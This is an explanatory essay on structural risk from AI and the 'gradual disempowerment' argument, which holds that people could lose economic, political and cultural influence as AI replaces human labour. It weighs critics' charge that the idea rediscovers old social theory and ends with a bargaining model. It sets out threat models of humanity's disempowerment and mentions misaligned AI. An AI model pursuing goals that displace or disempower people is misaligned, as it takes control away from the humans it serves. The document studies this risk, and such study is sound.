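# Is AI structural risk new? Safety researchers' replies to the charge that they rediscovered social theory

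## Structural risk from AI and the gradual disempowerment argument

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the danger that arises from how AI changes the incentives of many people and organisations, and the relations among them, rather than from a single accident or misuse. A short essay introduced the idea in 2019 to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The best-known argument of this kind, which dates from January 2025, is gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each, without any AI system seizing power. People disagree about whether any of this is new or whether social theorists had worked it out long before.

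### Accident, misuse and structure

Before 2019, analysts mostly sorted the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse means somebody uses a working system for bad ends, such as faking a politician's voice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, which is either the person who abused the technology or the machine that failed. The chain is often much longer, and a government could step in at many points along it.

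Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the European railway system before 1914. Train schedules interlocked, so a country that wanted to mobilise its army had to do it quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent account of the origins of the First World War, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a very large war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so the case counts as neither an accident nor misuse.

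The structural view differs from the misuse and accident views in how much changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the risk. Removing a malicious user's motive or access makes misuse less likely, and making an engineer more careful makes an accident less likely. In many situations, though, changing any single agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

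AI and the structure around it can affect each other. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI makes submarines and missiles easier to track, even a government with purely defensive aims has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that followed might involve no AI weapons. Structure can also affect how AI is used, as it did before one of Uber's self-driving cars was in a fatal crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim in time to brake, so a better vision system would not have helped much. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting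 the project.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, where Dafoe now works, give a tighter definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They list four areas of risk: misuse, mistakes, misalignment (an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend) and structural risks. They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. Their plan leaves out structural risks because, they explain, each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI company is badly placed to supply.

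### The six claims

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) discuss a risk of this sort. The six authors, most of them AI researchers, presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Most earlier writing on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) dealt with deliberate misuse or with a misaligned system that suddenly tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues ask what could go wrong without either.

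They stretch one word to do it. "Alignment" in AI safety usually means that an AI system does what people want of it. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole institutions as well, so that an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They do not maintain that present institutions are just, or that they satisfy everybody. Their argument then has six steps:

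1. People take part in large societal systems, such as governments and economies, which respond to human action and in turn shape the future. At present these systems are fairly well aligned, but nothing in their nature keeps them so.
2. They stay aligned in two ways: through deliberate human acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through their reliance on human labour and thought. The importance of that reliance is hard to see, because nobody has ever seen it missing.
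3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people also lose some of their power to align them by either route, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people do and widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in others. Economic power, for instance, can influence regulation in ways that produce more economic power.
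6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people end up disempowered, meaning that they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes to any meaningful extent. In the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The gradual disempowerment argument relies on people and firms following ordinary local incentives, not on a plot or a sudden leap in what AI can do. A firm hands decisions to AI because its competitors have done so and strict human oversight has become a handicap. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to have soon, which makes human workers a weaker alternative even before the machines arrive.

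Gradual disempowerment does not require a disobedient AI system. Suppose engineers fully solved single-single alignment, where one AI system reliably does what one person or organisation wants. Companies with obedient systems would still have the same reasons to replace their staff. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. This is a structural risk in the full sense by Shah and colleagues' test, because fixing any one system would not remove it.

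### Explicit and implicit alignment

The argument rests mostly on two ways of keeping an institution aligned. Explicit alignment means that people steer an institution on purpose. In politics they vote. In the economy they strike, boycott, buy from firms whose conduct they approve of, or refuse to work in certain industries. In culture they teach, criticise and moderate what others publish. Implicit alignment means that an institution serves people because it cannot run without their work, taxes, thought or obedience, whether or not anyone intends it to.

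Kulveit and colleagues explain it with a cup of coffee. A person in a rich country can count on being able to buy one. Behind the cup stand farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of whom are working for their own reasons and need not care about the drinker at all. The coffee arrives because the drinker has money to spend, and the drinker has money mainly because he or she can do work that somebody else will pay for. (The authors grant that this is the simplified picture. Real markets have monopolies and externalities, and the coffee trade has its share of them.)

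Much of the US economy works like this. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, can be counted as spending or as income. Consumer purchases make up about 70% of the spending, so most production depends on what people choose to buy. Payment for labour makes up about 60% of the income, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century. People spend their wages on purchases that in turn fund wages, which is why the economy looks as though someone had built it to serve them.

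If AI does the work more cheaply, income by default stops flowing mainly to workers. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households then have less to spend, and production shifts to serve whoever has the money. The explicit tools weaken at the same time. A strike has little force against an employer who can run the business without the strikers, and a boycott by people with little money costs a company little. Because much of explicit alignment depends on implicit alignment, "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that both will weaken together.

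Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines did not do this. The calculator took over arithmetic, but people still decided what was worth calculating and what the answer meant, whereas AI can increasingly do both. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, they call this "worker-replacing technological change". They also sketch a simple model in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last of these tasks is gone. The model is an illustration and its outcome depends on the assumed shrinkage, but it implies that a period of rising wages would not refute the argument.

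The 60% figure that Kulveit and colleagues use for labour's share of GDP needs qualifying, because a narrower measure has fallen. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charted labour's share of income in the nonfarm business sector, which fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics then reported a further fall in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. So "stable" is too strong, at least for this measure. But the share was already mostly between 54% and 57% by the 2010s, before today's AI systems existed, so AI cannot account for most of the fall. And more than half of the income still goes to people for working, which is far from the condition that the argument is about.

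Kulveit and colleagues find the same dependence outside the economy. States need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law, and culture needs people to carry it. They draw on the study of cultural evolution, which treats ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Some variants spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and crafts do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But beliefs that ruin the people who hold them have tended to disappear along with those people, which has limited how harmful a lasting culture could be. Once AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas among themselves, that limit may no longer hold.

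### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad would it be? Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome for each of the three systems.

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, while their share of influence shrinks. They might live on investments, government transfers or a universal basic income as labour's share of GDP tends towards zero. The economy would grow strongly, but more and more of its activity would consist of AI systems building and running things for purposes that have little to do with people. The state might deliver less crime, less petty corruption and better services, and elections would continue, but politicians would turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples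 in North America, some of whose art and inter-tribal ties are livelier than ever, even as their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The paper describes relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy appears rich. Rising prices can bring this about. AI systems and people need some of the same scarce resources, such as land, energy and raw materials, and these go to whoever can pay most. A household whose income doubles while the price of energy rises tenfold can afford only a fifth as much energy as before. Suppliers may also stop making resource-intensive goods for people once they are a small part of the market. Entertainment could then be almost free while necessities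 are unaffordable. In politics, absolute disempowerment means that people cannot understand the state's laws and its institutions treat them as an inconvenience. In culture, it means that people can neither follow nor benefit from the prevailing ideas, or are actively manipulated by them.

### A sibling account and the dispute over novelty

A year before Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, also argued that an AI catastrophe could come slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends or cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, making society less able to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares the process to a frog in slowly heating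 water and to climate change, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

Her example, set in 2040, is a "perfect storm" that she labels MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Several of the elements, such as bioterrorism and attacks on power grids, are misuse on their own, but their interaction makes the risk structural. Kulveit and colleagues cite her work as a related account, but their scenario could unfold without the growing fragility and eventual breakdown that hers requires. Society could keep working smoothly while serving people less and less.

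Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for using sociology, history and neighbouring fields only superficially, and for remaining technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as developing by its own logic and dictating social change. Other critics object that the idea is not new, since the loss of human control over markets, bureaucracies and machines is one of the oldest themes in social theory. The safety researchers have been open about the connection. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the word "structure" from social scientists and called for more social scientists and historians to work on AI policy, since many of them spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody intended. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens in the first of their six claims.

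Kulveit and colleagues reply to critics who call the pattern old that AI could bring an unprecedented change, the loss of the system's dependence on people. States have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocides, they write, but in all those cases the system still relied on people. That reliance gave people some influence over the system and meant that it would eventually collapse if it failed to support basic human needs.

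## What the rediscovery charge says and how to test it

The rediscovery charge is the criticism that AI safety researchers present established ideas from social science as their own, or as new. Critics use it to make three different complaints, often shifting between them within a paragraph. The first, missing credit, is that the researchers failed to cite the people who had the idea first. The second, redundancy, is that they added nothing to what earlier theorists had worked out. The third, which might be called deflation, is that AI poses no special danger because markets, bureaucracies and machines have been escaping human control for two centuries.

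None of these complaints follows from the others. A researcher can fail to cite Max Weber, the German sociologist of bureaucracy, and still say something he did not, or cite forty sociologists and add nothing to their work. An idea can also be old while the danger it describes is only now arriving. Each complaint needs different evidence. Checking the bibliography more or less settles the question of credit, while judging redundancy requires reading the older texts. Deflation is a claim about the world, so reading the history of ideas can't settle it.

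### Critics who put the Singularity in the past

The most compact version of the deflation charge is a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, by Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. The Singularity usually means a predicted moment when machines become more intelligent than people and change everything so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. Shalizi argued that it had already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918.

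Shalizi lists what a Singularity should involve and says that each item has already happened. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Human life changed massively and bewilderingly, including how people thought and organised themselves. The old limits of space and time fell away, and people embraced the merging of humans with machines. Vast inhuman systems for processing information and exercising control also appeared, which he identifies as the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, public or private. These systems pulled more and more of the world into their own sphere. He calls this tendency a "drive" for want of a better word, because "purpose" would make the systems sound too much like people. In his view, they calculate constantly but are not intelligent as people experience intelligence.

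Thirteen years later Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell applied the same idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in an essay for *The Economist*. Shalizi's summary of it, *On Shoggothim* (2023), takes its title from an internet joke that every language model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Farrell and Shalizi think the joke is right. They argue that a language model simplifies the chaos of what people have written on the web into something usable, so it is more like a library catalogue than a mind. Markets, corporations and states, including democratic ones, also simplify and repurpose human minds, so they see language models as recent and still minor members of an old family of monsters.

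Both texts come closer to deflation than to a complaint about missing credit, but the deflation is limited and offers very little comfort. Shalizi complained in 2010 that science fiction keeps placing in the future something that is plainly visible in the past. He did not think the past version was benign. Markets and bureaucracies, he wrote, treat men and women "like straw dogs", the ritual figures that people in ancient China threw away after the ceremony, and this includes the people whose minds and bodies make up those systems. Anyone who believes that has no reason to relax when another such system appears. "Still minor" also leaves room for growth, and Farrell and Shalizi allow that AI may turn out to matter a great deal, though in different ways than the old stories about superintelligence suggest.

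The deflation charge contains two claims, that AI has precedents and that it is not especially dangerous. To infer the second from the first, a critic also has to argue that people came through the earlier transformation well enough and that whatever brought them through still works.

That addition is a serious argument, probably the best one for deflation. Kulveit and colleagues raise it as an objection to their own view at the start of their paper, asking whether technological disruption hasn't usually left people better off. They answer that it did so only because thriving economies, states and cultures needed human participation. If they are right, the good record of the last two centuries is weak evidence about a period in which that need has gone, but it is much stronger evidence if they are wrong about why things went well.

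Shalizi's post, Farrell and Shalizi's essay and Ted Chiang's 2017 attack on AI fears all appeared before Kulveit and colleagues made the gradual disempowerment argument in January 2025. These earlier pieces criticized an older picture, in which a single machine becomes vastly more intelligent than people and pursues its own goals, and in effect recommended looking at institutions instead. Kulveit and colleagues do that, so the old criticism applies less to them than to their predecessors. But their focus on institutions also makes the redundancy charge more pressing, because there have been competing theories of how economies and states drift away from the people in them for well over a century, while sociology had few that competed with the older picture. Jedlička's 2026 complaint that AI safety researchers use sociology superficially belongs to this later round of criticism.

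### Chiang, Alexander and the argument from resemblance

Chiang, a science fiction writer, published his article on BuzzFeed under the headline "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism". In a standard AI safety thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys everything people value to make more of them. Chiang observed that this sounds a lot like a company maximising its profits. He suggested that billionaires such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because that was their own approach to business, and that they had unknowingly made "a devil in their own image".

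The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts the resemblance and extends it in his reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He argues that evolution selects for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and that none of them selects for the full range of things people care about. In his example, Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A future superintelligence would probably be in a similar position.

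Alexander rejects the step from "AI would resemble capitalism" to "so fears about AI are absurd". People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but no astronomer took that as evidence about whether black holes exist. He thinks Chiang's argument is worse, because corporations and the feared AI work in similar ways, so the likeness is more than a figure of speech. He compares the argument to noticing that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, declaring that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concluding that nobody will ever build a plant.

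This seems right, and Alexander could have taken the point further. A working example of a mechanism is normally a reason to think another is possible. If corporations are already non-human systems that can pursue one goal while ignoring most of what people value, a sceptic can no longer argue that such a system could never exist.

Alexander also objects to the diagnosis of projection, in which people unconsciously attribute their own faults to somebody else. He warns that amateurs who apply it to a real patient can explain away a true report, such as a wife's suspicion that her husband hates their children. He also thinks the diagnosis is too easy to make, and illustrates this by proposing that physicists imagined black holes because star physicists suck up the money that should go to the humanities. He disputes the history as well, saying that worries about superintelligent AI came mainly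 from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley's investors took an interest later. Even if the investors had raised the worries first, he argues, their motives would not show whether they were right, just as misconduct in Hollywood does not disprove global warming.

This answers the crudest form of the deflation charge, the inference that a danger isn't real because it resembles something old. It doesn't answer the redundancy charge, because a danger can be real even if the theory of it is second-hand. By agreeing so readily that capitalism and a dangerous AI work alike, Alexander arguably helps a critic who says that Marx and his successors already had the theory. The charge of missing credit doesn't come up in the exchange.

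Several of Alexander's readers thought he had completely misread Chiang. One, komponisto, said the article was about capitalism, not AI. On this reading, Chiang was saying that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous. That could work as an argument against AI risk only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. Another, danielsodash, agreed and proposed worrying about both, because capitalism running off with AI seemed possible and worrying even with the rather dim AI of the day. A third, pontifex, sided with Alexander and took Chiang to mean that capitalism is the real threat and AI a distraction.

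The headline supports pontifex's reading, though writers often do not choose their own headlines. Chiang's word for the imagined AI, "boogeyman", also supports it, because people generally use that word for things that do not exist. But komponisto is right about the logic. If Chiang's main point was that people should attend to capitalism first, he was making a claim about priorities, which Alexander's remarks on black holes and fusion plants do not address.

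One passage in Chiang's article, picked out by a commenter called Sniffnoy, does bear directly on AI. The notion of superintelligence is so vague, Chiang wrote, that it could just as easily mean a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems nobody else can follow. This is an objection to the theory of AI risk itself, but a weak one. Another reader pointed out that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, assuming that most of them would be safe to live with shows some lack of imagination.

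### What Kulveit and colleagues cite

Missing credit is the easiest complaint to check. The January 2025 version of *Gradual Disempowerment* lists about seventy references, none of them to Marx or Weber. It also omits Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who described how the self-regulating market took over society; Jacques Ellul, the French thinker who held that technique had become a force of its own; and Langdon Winner, the political theorist who wrote *Autonomous Technology*. Shalizi, Farrell and Chiang are missing too. The oldest entry is a 1961 paper by the economist Nicholas Kaldor, cited to support the point that labour's share of income had stayed steady, and the next oldest is Marshall McLuhan's 1962 book on printing.

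The list is better on the state. Besides Giddens, it includes these works:

- Charles Tilly's history of European states, for the claim that reliance on citizens pushed states to become more inclusive and responsive.
- Margaret Levi's work on taxation, for the claim that even basic functions such as collecting taxes depend on widespread voluntary compliance.
- Michael Lipsky's study of front-line officials, for the point that human discretion filters the law before it reaches anyone.
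- Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's book on rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens, and which can afford to ignore those citizens more.

These citations appear where Kulveit and colleagues make the most important claim in their argument, that governments serve people because governments need them. For politics, then, the researchers name the people who worked out the mechanism before them.

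The paper is thinner in the part of its related-work survey headed "Economics, History, and Sociology", where the earliest item dates from 2015. In that item Allan Dafoe, co-author of the 2019 essay on structural risk, asks how far economic and military competition dictates which technologies a society adopts. MacInnes and co-authors argue in a 2024 article that states under competitive pressure have to adopt whatever works, whether or not it is good for people. In a 2021 paper, Leggett describes corporations as machines with a single purpose, which the law can oblige to harm people where regulation is weak. That is close to Chiang's view, so Kulveit and colleagues do cite the comparison between AI and capitalism, though not from him. All three sources are reasonable to cite, but a sociologist who looks under that heading for the founders of sociology won't find them.

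Kulveit and colleagues readily credit earlier work in their own field. They quote Bostrom's 2002 remark that evolutionary development might slowly erode humanity's core values, and they say that one of the risks Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell catalogued in 2023 matches theirs. They do not claim a new social theory, and say they are generalising arguments that others had made separately about the economy and about culture. Their main claims of novelty are about AI itself, which they describe as the first technology with the potential to replace human thought in every role it plays in the evolution of culture. Showing that the theory is old therefore does not by itself contradict the point they care about most.

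A missing name may not count against safety researchers, because sometimes the idea has become common property. Robert Merton, an American sociologist who studied how scientists get and lose credit, called this "obliteration by incorporation". Muller, in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, describes it as what happens when a field absorbs an idea so completely that people keep using and teaching it but stop citing whoever had it first. An omission can be innocent, as in Shalizi's blog post, which calls the new systems "the coldest of all cold monsters", in quotation marks, without mentioning that the phrase is Nietzsche's and that Nietzsche was talking about the state.

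The excuse fits Kulveit and colleagues only partly. Obliteration by incorporation excuses a missing citation only when the field has already absorbed the idea. A sociologist can leave out Weber because every other sociologist has read him, but machine learning researchers share no such background in social theory, so those new to the argument can't tell which parts are a century old. Still, some of the older thinking arrives second hand through Giddens and Tilly, who both worked from the classics. On balance, the charge of failing to give credit holds for the classical critics of markets and technology but not for the political science of the state. Whether these gaps do any harm and whether the missing authors really said the same thing are separate questions.

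### Rediscovery, anticipation and adumbration

That last question is hard to answer fairly, because anyone who looks for predecessors will find some. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1916 that "everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it". Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, traces the line to that year's presidential address, "The Organisation of Thought". Whitehead meant that coming near a true theory is very different from grasping how it applies. If he was right, an earlier quotation proves very little by itself.

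Merton spent years on this problem. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he considered the thousands of cases in which scientists made the same discovery independently, sometimes at nearly the same time and sometimes years apart. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people turn their attention to the problem. Merton points out that this explanation was also discovered repeatedly, by Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among others, and he finds its main ingredients in Francis Bacon, some 350 years before his own paper.

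He was bothered that so many intelligent people had found the idea and none had taken it any further, as if it were condemned to "repetition without extension". Who said it first, he writes, is not the point. By that standard, a safety researcher who independently repeats one of Weber's ideas has done nothing shameful or even unusual, since AI has drawn fresh attention to an old problem. Testing the rediscovery charge therefore means checking whether the researcher has extended the idea.

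Merton defined these terms more precisely in "On the History and Systematics of Sociological Theory", the chapter that introduces his 1967 book *On Theoretical Sociology*. He reserves "rediscovery" for cases where the later idea is the same as the earlier one in substance or function. In an "anticipation", the two ideas overlap, but the earlier author did not focus on the idea in the same way or draw the same consequences. An "adumbration" is only a faint hint of the later idea, from which the earlier author drew hardly any consequences.

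He warned against what he called adumbrationism, the dedicated search for early versions of every new idea, which ends in treating even slightly similar ideas as identical. Hindsight makes this mistake easy. Once someone has stated an idea clearly, readers go back and find it in a passage of an old book that earlier readers passed over and the author may never have thought important.

The predecessors of gradual disempowerment within AI safety illustrate these distinctions. The 2018 comment by danielsodash about capitalism running off with AI is an adumbration, because it combines two of the right elements without developing them. Bostrom's 2002 remark goes a little further, because he saw that early choices might settle the outcome even if the decline itself took a long time. Critch and Russell's scenario is much closer. In it, companies automate their internal operations to move faster,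 then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies for the same reason. Once they form a closed loop, nothing they produce or consume gives them an incentive to protect human well-being, and eventually they do harm. This is the dependence argument for the economy, including its mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues add culture, the state, and the ways each can drag down the others. In Merton's terms, Critch and Russell's scenario is a strong anticipation of their argument and perhaps, for the economic part, the same argument.

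Shalizi's 2010 post is harder to classify. It describes large systems that people built, that nobody controls and that are indifferent to the people inside them. These are recognisably the systems Kulveit and colleagues worry about. But the post does not suggest that the systems might one day function without people, and readers who find that suggestion in it are probably interpreting it in light of ideas from 2025.

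### Four questions for a claim of novelty

Merton's distinctions help with old texts, but texts are only part of the dispute. Safety researchers say that AI has some feature that makes the old reassurances unreliable, and each such feature needs checking against the world as well as against the library. Four questions cover both:

1. Is the feature true of AI, either now or on a reasonable view of where AI is going?
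2. Was the feature absent from earlier systems such as markets, bureaucracies and industrial machines?
3. Had theorists already worked it out, in the sense of stating the mechanism and drawing the main consequences?
4. Does it change what anyone should do?

It helps to ask these questions about features rather than famous names. Hinkle (1982), in *Reconstructing the History of Sociological Theory*, complained that histories organised around great theorists start from each man's own vocabulary, which hinders systematic comparison. Arguments about AI and social theory have the same problem. "Marx said it" and "Marx never saw a language model" are both true in a sense, but neither does much to show whether an idea is new. A reader can, however, look up whether Marx thought employers could ever do without workers altogether, and what he expected to follow.

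The second and third questions are easy to confuse. The second is whether a feature is new in the world, and the third is whether earlier writers had already analysed it. A writer may have described, decades in advance, a machine or a kind of state that nobody could yet build. The redundancy charge then stands, and the earlier writer deserves the credit, but this doesn't support deflation, because the danger didn't yet exist when the writer described it. Conversely, some feature of bureaucracies might have been there all along without anyone analysing it properly until AI made it obvious. The researchers would then have added something to social theory without showing that AI is unlike what came before.

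The third question also needs a standard that does not decide the result in advance. A reasonable one is that earlier work contains an idea if it describes the mechanism and its main consequences, in whatever vocabulary. If a passing mention were enough, almost no idea would count as new. Merton opened his 1936 essay on unintended consequences, which sociologists still read, by admitting that the problem had been "touched upon by virtually every contributor to the long history of social thought". If earlier work had to discuss electronic computers, every idea about AI would count as new relative to work from before the 1940s, when no one wrote about them. In borderline cases, it is sensible to say how much of the idea the earlier work contained.

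The fourth question is needed because a difference can be real without changing what anyone should do. Suppose AI affects institutions in a way no earlier technology did, but the remedies are the ones that trade unionists and constitutional reformers have recommended for generations. The novelty would then matter more to historians of ideas than to governments. Chiang's complaint, as komponisto reads it, can also be considered under this question, because a claim about which danger deserves attention first is a claim about what to do.

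The competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI is a good test case. It passes the first question because it is plausibly real. It fails the second because European governments before 1914 already felt bound to mobilise as fast as their neighbours, and factory owners already bought machines to keep up with competitors. It also fails the third on the researchers' own evidence, since Dafoe and MacInnes had both analysed how competition forces choices on people who might prefer otherwise. Competitive pressure is therefore a real part of the danger but not a new one, and critics are correct that social theorists already understood it.

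In *On Shoggothim*, Shalizi says that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings", whereas a language model only takes in what human beings have produced. He meant this as a reason to find the older systems more remarkable. Kulveit and colleagues could accept the distinction and draw the opposite conclusion, because running on human beings is the limit they expect AI to remove. Both sides agree that the older systems needed people, but they disagree about how much protection that need ever gave and whether AI could end it.

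## The reply that institutions would no longer need people

Soon after Kulveit and colleagues released their paper in early 2025, a reader objected online that it overlooked an existing trend. Bureaucracies and corporations have long been taking power from people, the reader wrote, and gradual disempowerment would continue that process. The reader added that the paper had not explained what made the risk from AI distinct. Somebody replied that these organisations have needed to keep at least some people healthy and happy enough to run them, and that AI removes this need. The need never strictly limited how much power an organisation could take, this person added, but it tended to leave people something to bargain with.

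The objector thought this incomplete, because corporations can do only what they can persuade people to do, their directors have at least some human sympathies, and they have to worry that an employee will report a blatant crime. One of the paper's six authors joined in, rather puzzled, because the group had spent hours on this point. They had argued, explicitly about states, that a bureaucracy staffed by people can take only actions that people can think of and are willing to carry out.

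The objector largely accepted that but kept two complaints. The first was that economies and governments had never been well aligned, and people had prospered anyway. This misalignment is already visible in an economy that pursues GDP while ignoring inequality. The second was that the process looks the same as the old one until the last people are removed from decisions. The objector thought this last step requires AI systems with the wrong goals, which makes it a familiar kind of alignment failure.

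The complaint about the last step is partly right. A handloom weaver in the 1820s lost bargaining power to a machine in much the way an office worker might lose it to AI, and the weaver's loss was neither gradual nor partial. But the mill still needed spinners, mechanics and clerks. Employers came to depend on different workers, but as a group they still could not do without workers. The reply to the rediscovery charge is about how much institutions depend on people in total. If AI only shifts that dependence from some people to others, the objector is right that nothing new has happened yet, but if AI reduces the total, the difference begins well before institutions stop needing people altogether.

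### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Taxes are the simplest example of how being needed can protect people. Most of the US federal government's revenue comes from income and payroll taxes on individuals, so it loses money when people are ill, badly schooled or out of work. It also loses money when they stop cooperating, since no tax office can inspect every return. Officials therefore have a reason to keep people productive and reasonably content, regardless of how they feel about them. If AI systems do most of the work, the taxable income goes to the companies that own them. The government then has only a small number of taxpayers to keep happy, and it loses little money if everybody else is unwell or uneducated. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as existing governments in roughly this position, though political scientists dispute how far oil money explains how those governments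 behave.

Soldiers and police can refuse to obey. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described how President de Gaulle went to see General Massu and other commanders during the French student revolt of 1968. She argued that he went to ask for their support and made concessions to get it. He had to leave Paris because commands alone were not enough, whereas a president with an army of machines would not have needed to ask for its support.

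Human soldiers don't always restrain their rulers, and they commit atrocities that nobody ordered. Ferguson (2025) notes that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is among the leading researchers who think autonomous machines could behave more ethically in battle than people do. Arkin may be right, but his claim is about how a weapon behaves once somebody has lawfully sent it to war. Even a well-behaved robot army would free its commander from having to win anyone's support.

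Officials use judgement when they apply the law. A police officer lets a driver off with a warning, or a caseworker decides that a late form was not really late. Kulveit and colleagues cite Lipsky on this discretion. Staff shortages also make enforcement more lenient, because a state that has to pay an inspector for every inspection leaves many small offences alone. AI could remove both limits on enforcement, and the same change would remove much bribery and prejudice. People might well welcome it for years. They would notice the loss only when a government passed a law that human officials would have refused to enforce, or would have enforced slowly and badly.

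David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He added a benefit of being needed that doesn't come through tax or law. A government that needs people at their jobs has to let them travel and manage their own affairs without constantly asking permission. If those jobs disappear, the government has one less reason to allow that freedom.

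### A bargaining example

A toy model makes the reply more exact. Suppose an institution, such as a firm or a state, produces output Y each year while people cooperate with it. If they all withdrew their cooperation and the managers replaced them as well as they could, output would fall by a share c, to (1 − c)Y. Managers who care only about output will concede at most cY to keep people cooperating, because beyond that they would do better without them. The concessions might be wages, but they might also be schools, votes or legal rights, if we pretend that these have a price.

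If Y is 100 and c is 0.6, people can extract at most 60. If AI cuts c to 0.05, that ceiling drops to 5. If AI also increases output tenfold, so that Y is 1,000, the ceiling is 50, and Y would have to reach 1,200 to bring it back to 60. With a ceiling of 50, people could keep most of their old standard of living and might be quite comfortable for a while, but they would be disempowered in relative terms, because the largest share they could bargain for would have fallen from 60% to 5%.

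It stays comfortable only until rising prices for land and energy eat into the 50. Duvenaud expects something like this, with a long and pleasant period in which people live in luxury apartments and the machine economy keeps doubling in size, followed by a dangerous one in which some basic resource runs short again. Then a family living on an acre of land starts to look wasteful, because the same land and sunshine could run a great many AI systems. He says this is one of the fuzzier parts of his story, since keeping people alive might be so cheap that nobody bothers to stop.

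Replying to Kulveit and colleagues on the day they posted the paper, Matthew Barnett observed that groups commonly lose relative power as economies grow. His example was the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and hardly anyone now thinks that was bad. Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning. The English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see the new wealth appearing, yet mostly failed to get a share of it. As far as he knows, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Both can be right about the history, but the aristocrats lost power to other people, who went on to build courts and parliaments that protected them along with everyone else. Barnett's comparison is reassuring only if something similar would protect people who had lost power to machines.

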